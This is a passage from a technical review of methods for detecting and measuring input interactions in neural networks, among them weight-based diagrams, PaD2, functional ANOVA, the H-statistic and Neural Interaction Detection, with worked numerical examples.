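The rule also fails for the S-shaped units of the period. The next table uses one hidden unit with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and inputs of 0 or 1.

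| Weights | Bias | Signs | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0 | same | −0.28 |
| 2, 2 | −2 | same | 0 |
| 2, −2 | 0 | opposite | 0 |
| 2, −2 | −2 | opposite | −0.28 |

The rule gets both cases wrong when the bias is 0 and both right when the bias is −2. Whether it is correct here depends on the bias, which the rule does not take into account.

A diagram can still help rule out interactions, because inputs that share no hidden unit can't interact when the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives every input, so the diagram can't rule out any interactions until someone removes connections.

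Researchers still publish interpretation diagrams in 2026, and free software has made them easy to produce. Beck's *NeuralNetTools* describes a package for the statistical language R that draws them and computes each input's importance from the weights. Researchers also still use Garson's algorithm, despite its poor result in 2004. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* uses a method named after Garson to rank the factors that make a place good to live in, and describes the method's main advantage as needing no further training of the network.

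### Removing connections no larger than chance

Olden and Jackson proposed a way to thin out the connections in 2002. Even a network trained on pure noise has some large weights, so they asked how large a weight has to be before it means anything. Their randomization test works as follows:

1. Train the network on the real data, and record the product of weights along each path and the overall connection weight of each input.
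2. Shuffle the target values among the records. Each record keeps its inputs but gets the target of some other record, so any remaining relationship is accidental.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record the same quantities.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Keep a connection or an input only if its value in the real network is more extreme than in, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

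In the earlier network with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units, a reader had to consider 225 combinations of an input pair and a hidden unit. If the test leaves three inputs connected to each hidden unit, only 15 combinations remain, and a reader can examine each one along with the unit's bias.

The test requires a lot of computing, since 999 shuffles mean training 999 more networks. A more serious problem is that it can't separate interactions from main effects, because shuffling the targets destroys both. A connection that passes the test might therefore carry only a main effect. A test for interactions would need comparison data that keeps the main effects and removes only the interactions.

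Kingston and colleagues used a variant of the test that can also remove an interaction, because it keeps or removes a whole input according to its overall connection weight. In the network with units A and B, the overall weight of x1 is 0. Almost any network trained on shuffled targets would have an overall weight for x1 further from 0 by chance, so the variant would discard x1 and its interaction. Testing each path separately avoids this, because the products for x1, 2 and −2, are not added together.

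### Two networks with almost the same error

Kingston and colleagues tried their variant on data from a known rule. They generated an artificial time series of the kind that hydrologists use to model river flow:

x(t) = 0.3·x(t−1) − 0.6·x(t−4) − 0.5·x(t−9) + noise.

Each value depends on the values one, four and nine steps earlier. The rule is linear, so it has no interactions, and a network can represent it without hidden units. Kingston and colleagues started with a network that was far too large, with the 15 previous values as inputs and 5 hidden units. After each round of the test, they removed the inputs and hidden units that did no better than chance and retrained the network.

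They did this with two training methods. Backpropagation adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error, so it can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The other method searches from many random starting points at once. Both ended with the three correct inputs and no hidden units, backpropagation after seven rounds and the other method after four.

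The most instructive network is the one the wider search had produced after one round, with all 15 inputs and 2 hidden units. The table compares its overall connection weights with those of the final network.

| | True rule | 3 inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps back | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps back | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
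| 12 steps back | 0 | – | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | – | 3.530 |
| Error on noisy data | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The larger network put its two largest weights on inputs unrelated to the rule, yet its error was slightly lower than the smaller network's. When Kingston and colleagues plotted the outputs of both networks, the curves were almost the same. They concluded that a low error doesn't show that a network has found the right relationship, and that inspecting the weights is a better check.

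The nearly identical outputs also suggest that the weights may be poor evidence of how much an input affects the output. If the two irrelevant inputs moved the output as much as weights of 3.5 imply, the curves should have differed visibly. One possible explanation is that an S-shaped unit can change its output by only a limited amount. Suppose an input enters such a unit with weight 35, the unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, and its output weight is 0.1. The product of the two weights is 3.5, but the unit can never add more than 0.1 to the sum at the output. Kingston and colleagues don't report the separate weights, so it is unclear whether their large network learned a false relationship or only appears to have.

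The rule of opposite signs would give the wrong result on the same data. A single hidden unit operating on the nearly linear part of its activation curve can represent the true rule with one positive and two negative incoming weights. A reader applying the sign rule would then conclude that the value one step back interacts with both of the others, although the true rule is additive.

*Methodological issues in building, training, and testing artificial neural networks* (2006), a guide for ecologists, recommends comparing every network with a standard linear model and using the linear model if it predicts as well or better, on the grounds that there are then no interactions or curves that need modelling. This is a sensible way to choose a model, and it would have led to the right choice for the 15-input network, which predicted no better than a linear model in any practical sense. But the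 comparison doesn't establish that a network contains no interactions, and that network's two hidden units could still have contained some.

### Plots of the response

Other researchers looked at how the output responds to the inputs. With two inputs, the whole function can be shown in one plot. The epidemiologists Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) trained networks to separate people with a disease from people without it, using two strong risk factors. They plotted the output over all combinations of the two factors for networks with zero, three and five hidden units. The network with three units didn't fully separate the groups. The one with five did better, but the researchers suspected that it might be fitting chance patterns in the sample. They speculated that networks would suit pattern recognition but would be a poor choice where each predictor has its own distinct effect.

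With more inputs, one plot is no longer enough. It is also unclear which network to plot, because training the same network twice from different random initial weights usually gives two different solutions. Intrator and Intrator addressed this problem in *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network models* (1997) and *Interpreting neural-network results* (2001) by combining many trained networks and interpreting what the combination does.

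The outputs of different networks, or their slopes, can be averaged, but averaging their weights would not work because hidden units have no fixed order. In the earlier example, swapping A and B changes the list of weights but not the function. If the original list is averaged with the swapped one, the two output weights, 1 and −1, average to zero, and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. Five hidden units can be ordered in 120 ways without changing the function.

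The Intrators also developed a measure called the generalized weight. For a network that outputs a probability, it is the slope of the logit with respect to one input at a given record. In logistic regression, this slope is the input's coefficient, which is the same for every record. In a network, it can vary from record to record, and the pattern of variation can reveal an interaction.

Suppose the logit is x1² + x2. The generalized weight of x1 is then 2·x1, which depends only on x1, so all the records lie on one line when we plot it against x1. If the logit is x1·x2, the generalized weight of x1 is x2. Records with the same x1 can then have different weights, so the points scatter, and sorting them by x2 shows where the scatter comes from. The plot can therefore distinguish a curved effect from an interaction, which a single number for each input can't do. Because it uses the logit, it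 also avoids the false interactions that appear when additive effects on the logit turn into probabilities.

A person still has to choose which pairs of inputs to plot. With ten inputs, there are 90 possible plots of one input's generalized weight sorted by another input. Higher-order interactions would require splitting the data further.

The Intrators tested their method on simulated data from known models and applied it to a network that predicted death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis. In 1997, they warned that networks may sometimes be misleading, especially when the solutions vary a lot. In 2001, they were more confident and concluded that networks can be interpreted reliably with enough regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions during training.

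They also insisted on skip-layer connections, which run directly from the inputs to the output. These connections can carry the linear part of each effect, so the hidden units only have to model curves and interactions. The NeuralNetTools software removes these connections before it computes Garson's scores, so the scores leave out much of the inputs' effect on the output.

Later users could calculate generalized weights with the R package *neuralnet* (Fritsch, Guenther and Wright, 2019). The package treats networks as extensions of generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression (Günther and Fritsch, 2010).

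### PaD2: a score for every pair

In 2006, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek published PaD2, a method that uses mixed second derivatives to score each pair of inputs. They named it after PaD, an earlier method that used partial derivatives to score single inputs.

For S-shaped hidden units and an output that is their weighted sum, the second derivative is

∂²y/∂x1∂x2 = Σ v · w1 · w2 · s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), with one term for each hidden unit.

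Here w1 and w2 are the weights from the two inputs to the unit, v is its output weight, and s is its output for a given record. The product v · w1 · w2 uses only connection weights, so it can be read from an interpretation diagram. The factor s(1 − s)(1 − 2s) measures how sharply the unit's curve bends at that record. It is positive when s is below 0.5, negative when s is above 0.5, and close to zero on the flat ends of the curve. The bias affects the result through s, so PaD2 includes the information that the rule of opposite signs lacks.

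If the output node also has an S-shaped function, the formula gains a second term containing the product of the two inputs' slopes. This term is usually nonzero even when the inputs' effects on the logit are additive, so PaD2 counts interactions that come only from the scale of the output.

The second derivative differs from record to record. PaD2 squares it for each record and adds up the squares, so positive and negative values can't cancel. An example is the single unit from the table of S-shaped units, which has weights of 2 and 2, a bias of −2 and an output weight of 1.

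| x1, x2 | Output | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.12 | +0.32 |
| 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | −0.32 |

The squared second derivatives add up to about 0.20, but the double difference is zero. Both numbers are correct, because the double difference equals the sum of the second derivative over the square between the four points, where the positive and negative parts cancel. The interaction is real, and PaD2 detects it, if the inputs are measurements that can take any value between 0 and 1. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the four outputs are additive, and PaD2 reports an interaction that cannot occur in any record.

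Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek tried PaD2 on synthetic data and on a network that predicts the density of brown trout nests in rivers from ten habitat measurements. For the trout network, the method scores and ranks all 45 pairs of measurements. The objection that Olden and colleagues raised about single inputs also applies here. Nobody knows which habitat variables truly interact, so only the synthetic data can show whether the method ranks pairs correctly.

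The list is also limited to pairs, so it can't distinguish a third-order interaction from three separate pairwise interactions. PaD2 depends on smooth hidden units. In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, because the function consists of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. For the AND network, it is zero at (0,0) and (1,1) and undefined at the other two points. Researchers who later applied second derivatives to deep ReLU networks first had to replace the bends with smooth curves.

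## Splitting a network's output into main effects and interactions, 1993 to 2026

PaD2 needs the connection weights and a smooth formula for the output. Other methods need neither, because they only run the network on chosen inputs and split the function it computes into main effects and interactions. They work the same way for a network with any number of hidden layers and for a model with no weights.

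*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) traces the decomposition of a function into main effects and interactions to Hoeffding, who proposed it in 1948 for a problem in statistics, and Sobol, who proposed it in 1969 for numerical integration. In the early 1990s, Sobol used it to define indices that measure how much of the variation in an output comes from each input or set of inputs. Engineers adopted these indices to study computer simulations, which, like neural networks, are easy to run but hard to read.

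### Functional ANOVA

The general definition settles whether inputs interact, but when they do, there are many ways to divide the output between the interaction and the main effects. Functional ANOVA, also called the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition, picks out one division by using averages. It requires a probability distribution for the inputs. For two inputs, it has the form

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

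The terms come from these steps:

1. f0 is the average output.
2. f1(x1) is the average output for a given value of x1, minus f0. The same calculation for x2 gives f2.
3. f12(x1, x2) is what remains after subtracting f0, f1 and f2 from the output.

With more inputs, the steps continue through all pairs, triples and larger sets. The term for each set is the output averaged over the inputs outside the set, minus the terms already found. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

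The AND network, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, shows how this works. Let two fair coin tosses set its inputs.

| x1, x2 | Output | f0 | f1 | f2 | f12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Every entry in the last three columns is 1/4 or −1/4, so each column has a variance of 1/16. The output has a variance of 3/16. The interaction accounts for a third of that, and the main effects account for the other two thirds, even though the network can be written as the single product x1·x2.

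A Sobol index is the variance of one term divided by the variance of the output. Here it is 1/3 each for x1, x2 and the pair. The total index of an input is the sum of the Sobol indices of all the terms that contain it, so x1 and x2 each have a total index of 2/3. An input's total index minus its own Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from its interactions.

### The same network with different inputs

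The one-third share depends on both the network and the probabilities of the coin tosses. Suppose each input is 1 with probability p, still independently of the other.

| p | Variance from each main effect | Variance from the interaction | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0081 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.0729 | 0.0081 | 5% |

In general, the share is (1 − p)/(1 + p). When p is 0.9, x2 is usually 1, so x1 usually has its full effect and looks like an input that acts alone. When p is 0.1, x2 is usually 0, so x1 usually has no effect.

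The double difference is 1 in every row. A risk model that combines two rare conditions in this way could therefore seem to be mostly interaction in the general population and almost additive in a clinic where most patients have both conditions. Both results are correct, but a reported share means little without the input distribution used to compute it. Like the double difference, the share also depends on the scale of the output.

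### Every interaction that contains a pair

With more than two inputs, a pair can interact on its own and also as part of larger sets. Roustant (2013), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for interactions*, describes an index that covers all of these at once. The total interaction index of a pair adds up the variances of every term that contains both inputs. Computing it doesn't require finding those terms, because it equals a quarter of the average squared double difference:

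1. Draw a random record, and draw new values for xi and xj.
2. Run the network on the four combinations of old and new values, keeping all other inputs as they were.
3. Square the double difference of the four outputs.
4. Repeat, average the squares and divide by 4.

In the AND network with fair coins, both inputs change in a quarter of the draws, and the double difference is then 1 or −1. It is zero in the other draws. Its square therefore averages 1/4, and dividing by 4 gives 1/16, which is the variance of f12.

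Squaring keeps opposite signs from cancelling, as in PaD2, so the index detects the pair x1 and x2 in three-input parity even though the pair's averaged interaction is zero. A quarter of the draws give a double difference of −2 or 2, and the rest give 0. The average square is therefore 1, and the index is 1/4, which is the entire variance of the output.

If the index is zero, the two inputs don't interact. Roustant credits Giles Hooker with using this result in machine learning in 2004. Hooker's method searches a trained model for additive structure. It scores the interaction among a set of inputs by how far the model's function is from the nearest function without that interaction. For the AND network with fair coins as inputs, the nearest additive function is −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2. It differs from every output by 1/4, so the average squared error is 1/16 again.

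Roustant tests the total interaction index on a function of six inputs, the sum of a cosine that contains x1, x3 and x5 and a sine that contains x2, x4 and x6. Of the 15 pairs, the nine that mix the two groups have an index of exactly zero, and the other six have indices between 4% and 8% of the variance. A graph with a line for each nonzero pair therefore consists of two separate triangles, which show that the function splits into two parts. For x1 and x5, the pair's own term accounts for 5.5% of the variance, and the total interaction index is 7.8%. The difference is the three-way interaction among x1, x3 and x5.

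For smooth functions, the index can't exceed a constant times the average squared mixed second derivative, and PaD2 sums the squares of that same derivative. A small PaD2 score is therefore good evidence that a pair hardly interacts, at least if the records cover the input distribution well. But Roustant warns against using these derivatives to rank interactions, as PaD2 does. The function 0.01·sin(100·x1)·sin(100·x2) stays within 0.01 of zero, yet its mixed second derivative reaches 100, so PaD2 could rank this pair first despite its tiny effect on the output.

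### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008) built the best-known interaction score in this group from partial dependence, which Friedman had introduced in 2001. Their paper, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, is about models that add up many if-then rules. To find the partial dependence on x1 at the value 3, we set x1 to 3 in every record, leave the other inputs alone, run the model on all the records and average the outputs. Repeating this for other values of x1 gives a curve, or a surface if we fix two inputs at a time.

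If xj and xk don't interact, the surface is the sum of the two curves, apart from a constant. The H-statistic measures the departure from that sum. After shifting each partial dependence so that its average is zero,

H² = Σ [Fjk − Fj − Fk]² / Σ Fjk²,

where both sums run over the records, Fjk is the surface, and Fj and Fk are the curves.

For the AND network with fair coins, the bracket equals the column f12, so the numerator over the four input combinations is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The shifted outputs are −1/4 three times and 3/4 once, and their squares sum to 3/4, the denominator. H² is therefore 1/3, and H is 0.58. With p = 0.9, H falls to 0.23. Some users report H and others H², so the same interaction can appear as 0.58 or 0.33.

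Friedman and Popescu also defined a version that tests whether one input interacts with any of the others. An analyst can calculate it for every input and then examine pairs only among the inputs that score high. For three inputs, the numerator compares their joint partial dependence with what the pairs and single inputs already explain. The calculation can be slow because every point on a pair's surface is an average over all the records. With 1,000 records, one surface takes up to a million runs of the model.

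A trained model can have a nonzero H just because its training data were noisy. The randomization test of Olden and Jackson doesn't help here, since shuffling the targets destroys main effects as well as interactions. Friedman and Popescu solved this problem with artificial data that keep the main effects:

1. Fit an additive model to the real data.
2. Shuffle its errors among the records, and add them to its predictions to make new targets.
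3. Train a full model on these targets, and calculate H.
4. Repeat, and compare the real H with the results.

They tried the method on 5,000 simulated records with 100 inputs, of which only eight affected the output. Three of the eight formed a three-way interaction, two interacted as a pair, and three had separate effects. Using H, with ten artificial datasets for comparison, they identified the five interacting inputs and found no interactions for the other three. Two of those three had linear effects in opposite directions, which can make the sign rule of the interpretation diagram wrongly indicate an interaction. They also found that x1 and x2 interacted jointly with x3 and with no other input among the first ten.

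### When H misleads

The denominator of H contains only the pair's joint effect, so H can be large for a pair that barely affects the output. If the AND network had a third input and computed AND(x1, x2) + 10·x3, again with fair coins, most of the variation would come from x3, but H for x1 and x2 would still be 0.58. Friedman and Popescu suggested dividing by the variation of the whole output instead when only influential interactions are of interest. This lowers the score in the example to 0.05.

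*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a case where this may have caused a wrong ranking. The test used boosted decision trees trained on simulated data in which x1 and x2 interact. H ranked the pairs (x8, x9) and (x7, x10) highest, though none of those four inputs affects the true output. The model may have learned a little noise about them. Each pair's joint effect was close to zero, so even a tiny irregularity could make up most of it.

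Averaging causes a different failure in three-input parity, where the partial dependence of every pair is flat, so H for a pair is zero divided by zero. The test of one input against all the others still gives 1 for each input, but only the statistic for all three inputs identifies which inputs interact.

Plotting a separate curve for each record before averaging can reveal such cases. Each of these individual conditional expectation curves shows how the output for one record changes as one input varies. *Data-Driven Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating each curve's spread and then averaging the spreads, so that opposite effects can't cancel. For x1·x2 with inputs of −1 or 1, the average curve for x1 is flat, but half of the individual curves rise and half fall, so their average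 spread is 1.

Herbinger and colleagues (2024) developed a way to divide the data into regions in which the individual curves are similar. For x1·x2, dividing by x2 gives one region where x2 is 1 and the output is x1, and another where x2 is −1 and the output is −x1. A single curve then describes each region accurately. The method produces a short set of rules for when an effect changes, instead of an interaction score. It works well if a few divisions are enough, but an effect that varies smoothly with many other inputs needs many small regions.

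### Testing whether the data need an interaction

In 2008, the same year as the H-statistic, Sorokina and colleagues used a different test: they checked whether a model that can't contain a certain interaction predicts worse than one that can. Their models, called Additive Groves, add up large decision trees and average many such sums. To test a pair of inputs, they trained one model without restrictions and another in which no single tree could use both inputs. The restricted model is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of the two inputs, so by definition it contains no interaction between them. If it predicts new records clearly worse than the unrestricted model, the pair interacts.

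With enough data from the AND network, its inputs set by fair coin flips, the unrestricted model would predict the output perfectly. The best restricted model would be the additive function above, which has a typical error of 1/4.

The test has two advantages over H. It measures a loss of accuracy, so an irrelevant pair can't score high because of a small denominator. It also evaluates both models on real records rather than invented combinations of inputs. But it tests for interactions in the data, not in an already trained network. It also requires training a restricted model for each pair, which means 45 models for ten inputs.

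Correlated inputs can hide an interaction from the test, since an additive model fits AND perfectly when x1 and x2 are always equal.

### Correlated inputs

Partial dependence has the opposite problem with correlated inputs. It replaces one input's value without changing the rest, so it can combine a height of 190 centimetres with the weight of a small child. Oh (2026) notes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that such replacements force the model to extrapolate. The network still returns an output, but no training example shows whether it is sensible. H and the total interaction index both use these outputs.

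A network may learn x1·x2 from records in which both inputs average zero and are nearly equal. On these records, x1·x2 is almost the same as x1², which has no interaction. Yet H for this network is 1, its highest value for independent inputs, because both partial dependence curves are flat. Friedman and Popescu call an interaction of this kind spurious when the true relationship is additive. Their method for discouraging such interactions during training works only for models made of decision trees.

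In a 2007 paper, Hooker extended functional ANOVA to dependent inputs. The extended method fits all the terms together so that the main effects explain as much as they can under the real distribution of the inputs, and the interaction terms contain only what is left. Suppose that each input to the AND network equals 1 in half of the records, and that the two inputs agree in 90% of records. The best additive function is then −0.05 + x1/2 + x2/2. Its error is 0.05 on the two common combinations and 0.45 on the two rare ones. The interaction's share of the variance is 9%, down from 33% when the inputs are independent.

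This method can no longer fully divide the rest of the variance between the inputs. The main effects of x1 and x2 each have a variance of 0.0625, but their sum has a variance of 0.225. The extra 0.1 comes from the correlation between the inputs, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu published in 2020, keep each record close to its original values. The method divides the range of an input into narrow bins. For each record in a bin, it moves the input from the lower edge to the upper edge and records the change in the output. It averages these changes within each bin and adds up the averages from left to right to draw a curve. For pairs of inputs, it does the same with double differences in the cells of a grid.

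If a network computes x1·x2 and the two inputs are nearly equal, the slope along x1 is x2, which is close to x1. Adding up these slopes gives a curve of about x1²/2 for x1, and the same steps give about x2²/2 for x2. The sum of the two curves is close to x1·x2 on the data, so almost no interaction is left, even though H is 1 for the same network.

Which of these results to use depends on the purpose. Predicting what the network would do with unfamiliar inputs requires the interaction that H detects, but describing its behaviour on ordinary records does not.

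### How large are the interactions in real networks?

Mean dimension summarizes a function's interactions in one number, the average order of its functional ANOVA terms weighted by their shares of the variance. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and the AND network with fair-coin inputs has a mean dimension of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33.

A function of 784 inputs has more than 10^236 terms, but mean dimension doesn't require calculating them. It equals the sum of the inputs' total indices, because a term of order three counts once in the total index of each of its three inputs. Each input's total index comes from changing that input alone and averaging half the squared change in the output.

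Hoyt and Owen used this shortcut on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels and classifies 98.5% of new images correctly. The network computes a score for each digit and then turns the ten scores into probabilities. Across 13 distributions of the pixels, the mean dimensions of the scores ranged from 1.35 to 1.92. High-order interactions therefore contribute little. Even at 1.92, terms of order 100 or more can have at most about 1% of the variance, though pairs alone could have 92%.

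The mean dimensions of the probabilities were much higher, mostly between 3 and 20, because converting scores to probabilities exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products. Two estimates for the digit 1 were 936 and 4,109, although the mean dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, 784. In both cases the pixels were random noise and the probability of a 1 hardly varied, so the calculation divided by a variance close to zero.

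The pixels were independent in all 13 distributions, and the resulting images look nothing like handwriting. To reduce this problem, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, converted the pixels of small colour photographs into combinations that are uncorrelated across the dataset, and changed those instead.

| Network | Mean dimension | Errors on new images |
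|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

LeNet-5 has only a few layers, while the other two have more than 100. Mean dimension rose during training and then levelled off. Adding layers also raised it, but by less each time. ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers reached 6.14, 7.65 and 7.80.

These numbers aren't comparable with those for the digit network, because the inputs are combinations of pixels and the output is a measure of prediction error. Uncorrelated inputs can also depend on each other, which probably explains why Hahn and colleagues obtained averages as low as 0.79 in some layers of LeNet-5, even though a true mean dimension can't be below 1.

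Their experiments with independent inputs are easier to interpret. They trained a small network on a standard test function with a known mean dimension of 1.24, and the network's was 1.241. In its first layer, the mean dimension averaged 1.008 for the weighted sums and 1.189 after the ReLU, which confirms that the interactions arise at the nonlinear step. A network can also have sizeable interactions before training. With random weights and 200 inputs, the mean dimension was 1.86 for ReLU units and 1.05 for smooth S-shaped units.

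Both studies used networks that are small by today's standards, and the method requires a lot of computation for larger ones. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) describes the computation needed for direct estimation as a major drawback. With 784 pixels, each round of sampling takes 785 runs of the network. Using the total interaction index to find which pixels interact would take about 308,000 per round.

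When a network has few inputs, scoring each pair of inputs is practical and more informative. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider, 2026) describes a network with 331 weights, trained to predict the daily change in snow albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects. Its four inputs are the current albedo, the air temperature, the snowfall and the height of the sun at noon. The table gives H for all six pairs.

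| Pair | H | H² |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and temperature | 0.18 | 3.2% |
| Snowfall and sun | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| Snowfall and temperature | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| Snowfall and albedo | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Albedo and sun | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| Albedo and temperature | 0.04 | 0.2% |

The network also receives two products as inputs, albedo times temperature and albedo times snowfall. Neither pair has a high H, even though these inputs could have made interactions easy to learn.

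In Friedman and Popescu's formula, H² is the interaction's share of the variance in a pair's joint effect. Charbonneau and colleagues interpret it as a share of the variance in the network's predictions, and conclude that each pair's interaction accounts for less than 5% of that variance. If the inputs were independent, the joint effect couldn't vary more than the predictions, so the interaction's share of the predictions' variance would be smaller still. But the inputs are correlated. Sun and temperature, the pair with the highest H, both follow the seasons, so their partial dependence includes combinations such as summer temperatures with winter sun. Charbonneau and colleagues report that the values stayed stable when they took the correlations into account.

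Because the pairwise interactions were weak, four accumulated local effects curves, one for each input, could describe the network. According to these curves, snow tends to get brighter when more than about 2 millimetres of new snow falls, measured as water, and darker when the air is warmer than about −4 °C. Fifty more networks, trained from different initial weights, produced curves of similar shape, except at extreme values with few records. The six values of H support the four-curve description but don't prove it complete, because they don't cover the four possible three-way interactions or the one four-way interaction.

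## Detecting interactions from the weights of deeper networks, 2017 to 2025

The snow network has only six pairs of inputs, but a network with 1,000 inputs has 499,500, and calculating H for every pair would take far too many runs. In 2017, Tsang and colleagues returned to the connection weights. Their algorithm, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), uses the weights to score interactions of any order in a network with several hidden layers, without running the trained network.

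### How NID scores a set of inputs

Inputs that interact must share a hidden unit, but in a fully connected network all inputs do. NID therefore measures how strongly the inputs in a set meet at each unit of the first hidden layer:

1. Train the network with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, which pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
2. For each unit in the first hidden layer, follow every path to the output, multiply the absolute weights along it, and add up the products. The total is the unit's aggregated weight.
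3. Find the smallest absolute weight with which any input in the set enters the unit, and multiply it by the aggregated weight.
4. Add up the results over all units in the first hidden layer.

The aggregated weight extends the products in Garson's algorithm to deeper networks. Suppose a first-layer unit feeds two second-layer units with weights 2 and −1, and these have output weights of 0.5 and 3. Ignoring signs, the aggregated weight is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4. Tsang and colleagues proved that a change in the first-layer unit's output changes the network's output by at most this factor, provided that no hidden unit's activation function is steeper than 1, which holds for ReLU. The actual slope can be much smaller in magnitude. In the example it is −2 when both second-layer units are active, because the two paths have opposite signs.

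NID uses absolute values, so recoding smokers as 0 instead of 1 doesn't change its score, though it does change the result of the interpretation diagram's sign rule. The score does depend on the units of measurement, because switching an input from metres to centimetres divides its weight by 100 in an otherwise identical network. The inputs therefore need a common scale before training.

### Ranking sets of every size

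NID can score every pair of inputs but not every larger set, so it uses a greedy search for the larger sets. At each first-layer unit, it sorts the inputs by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. With 30 inputs and 140 first-layer units, this gives at most 4,060 candidates instead of more than a billion. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) notes that the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of units times the number of inputs.

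In the following example, three units each have an aggregated weight of 1.

| Unit | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Weight of x3 | Top pair | Strength of that pair | Strength of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | x1, x2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | x2, x3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | x1, x3 | 2 | 1 |

At any single unit, a set of inputs can't score higher than any of its subsets, because adding an input can't raise the minimum. But each of the three units here scores a different pair highest, while all three add to the triple's score. The triple's total is 3 and each pair's is 2, so NID ranks the triple first and drops the pairs as redundant.

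The ranking doesn't show where the real interactions end. To choose a cut-off, NID trains an additive model with a small network for each input and another for each of the top-ranked sets. It adds sets one at a time until the model predicts new records as well as the original network. When the task was to predict Californian house prices from eight inputs, the top-ranked set was longitude and latitude, and the model typically needed only two interactions. These closed 99% of the gap in predictive performance between the model without interactions and the full network.

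### Why the smallest weight

Tsang and colleagues compared six ways of averaging the weights at a unit, from the maximum to the minimum. They wanted an interaction score that is zero when one of the inputs has zero weight, and that changes little when an already large weight grows. These requirements exclude the ordinary mean. For two inputs with weights of 10 and 0.1, the mean is 5.05, although the second input barely affects the unit. On ten test functions, ranking interactions by the minimum placed the most correct ones ahead of the first false one.

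A simple argument also supports using the minimum. If a ReLU unit's inputs are 0 or 1, switching on an input with weight 0.1 raises the unit's output by between 0 and 0.1, whatever the other input is. The double difference is the difference between two such effects, so it can't exceed 0.1 in size. In a network with one hidden layer, the pair's double difference therefore can't exceed its NID score in size. It can be much smaller, because NID adds absolute values, while the interactions at different units can cancel.

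The double difference also depends on the biases, which NID does not use. For the unit from the first section, ReLU(x1 + x2 + b), the NID score is 1 × min(1, 1) = 1 for every value of b.

| Bias | What the unit computes | Double difference | NID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sum of the inputs | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | AND | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | Always 0 | 0 | 1 |

The problem is milder when the inputs include both negative and positive values, as they did in most of Tsang and colleagues' tests. With inputs of −1 or 1, the double difference is 2 for a bias of 0 and 1 for a bias of −1, so both units have an interaction. Tsang and colleagues also fitted a quadratic function to a unit with a bias of zero, for inputs between −1 and 1, and found that the coefficient of x1·x2 was always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight. But a large enough positive or negative bias still removes the interaction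 without changing the score.

### Keeping main effects out of the shared units

A unit like the one with a bias of 0 can cause false positives in practice. A network can pass two main effects through one hidden unit, and NID then detects an interaction between them. Tsang and colleagues therefore tried adding a small separate network for each input, with its output going straight into the final sum. The penalty on weights applies only to the main network, so it is smaller when the separate networks learn the main effects.

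Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, solve the same problem differently for car insurance. An insurer already has a regression model that predicts the number of claims and doesn't want to replace it. Havrylenko and Heger add a neural network to the model's predictions and set the network's output weights to zero, so that training starts from the existing model and adds what it lacks. They then use NID to rank the pairs in the added network. Because a NID score doesn't show the shape of an interaction, they fit a small regression for each top pair, trying forms such as a product or a product of squares, and recommend the one that improves the predictions most.

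### Interactions that form after the first layer

NID can also miss an interaction completely. For example, one first-layer unit might compute ReLU(x1), another ReLU(x2), and a second-layer unit the AND of the two results. Each first-layer unit gives one of the inputs a weight of zero, so NID scores the pair zero, although the pair's double difference is 1.

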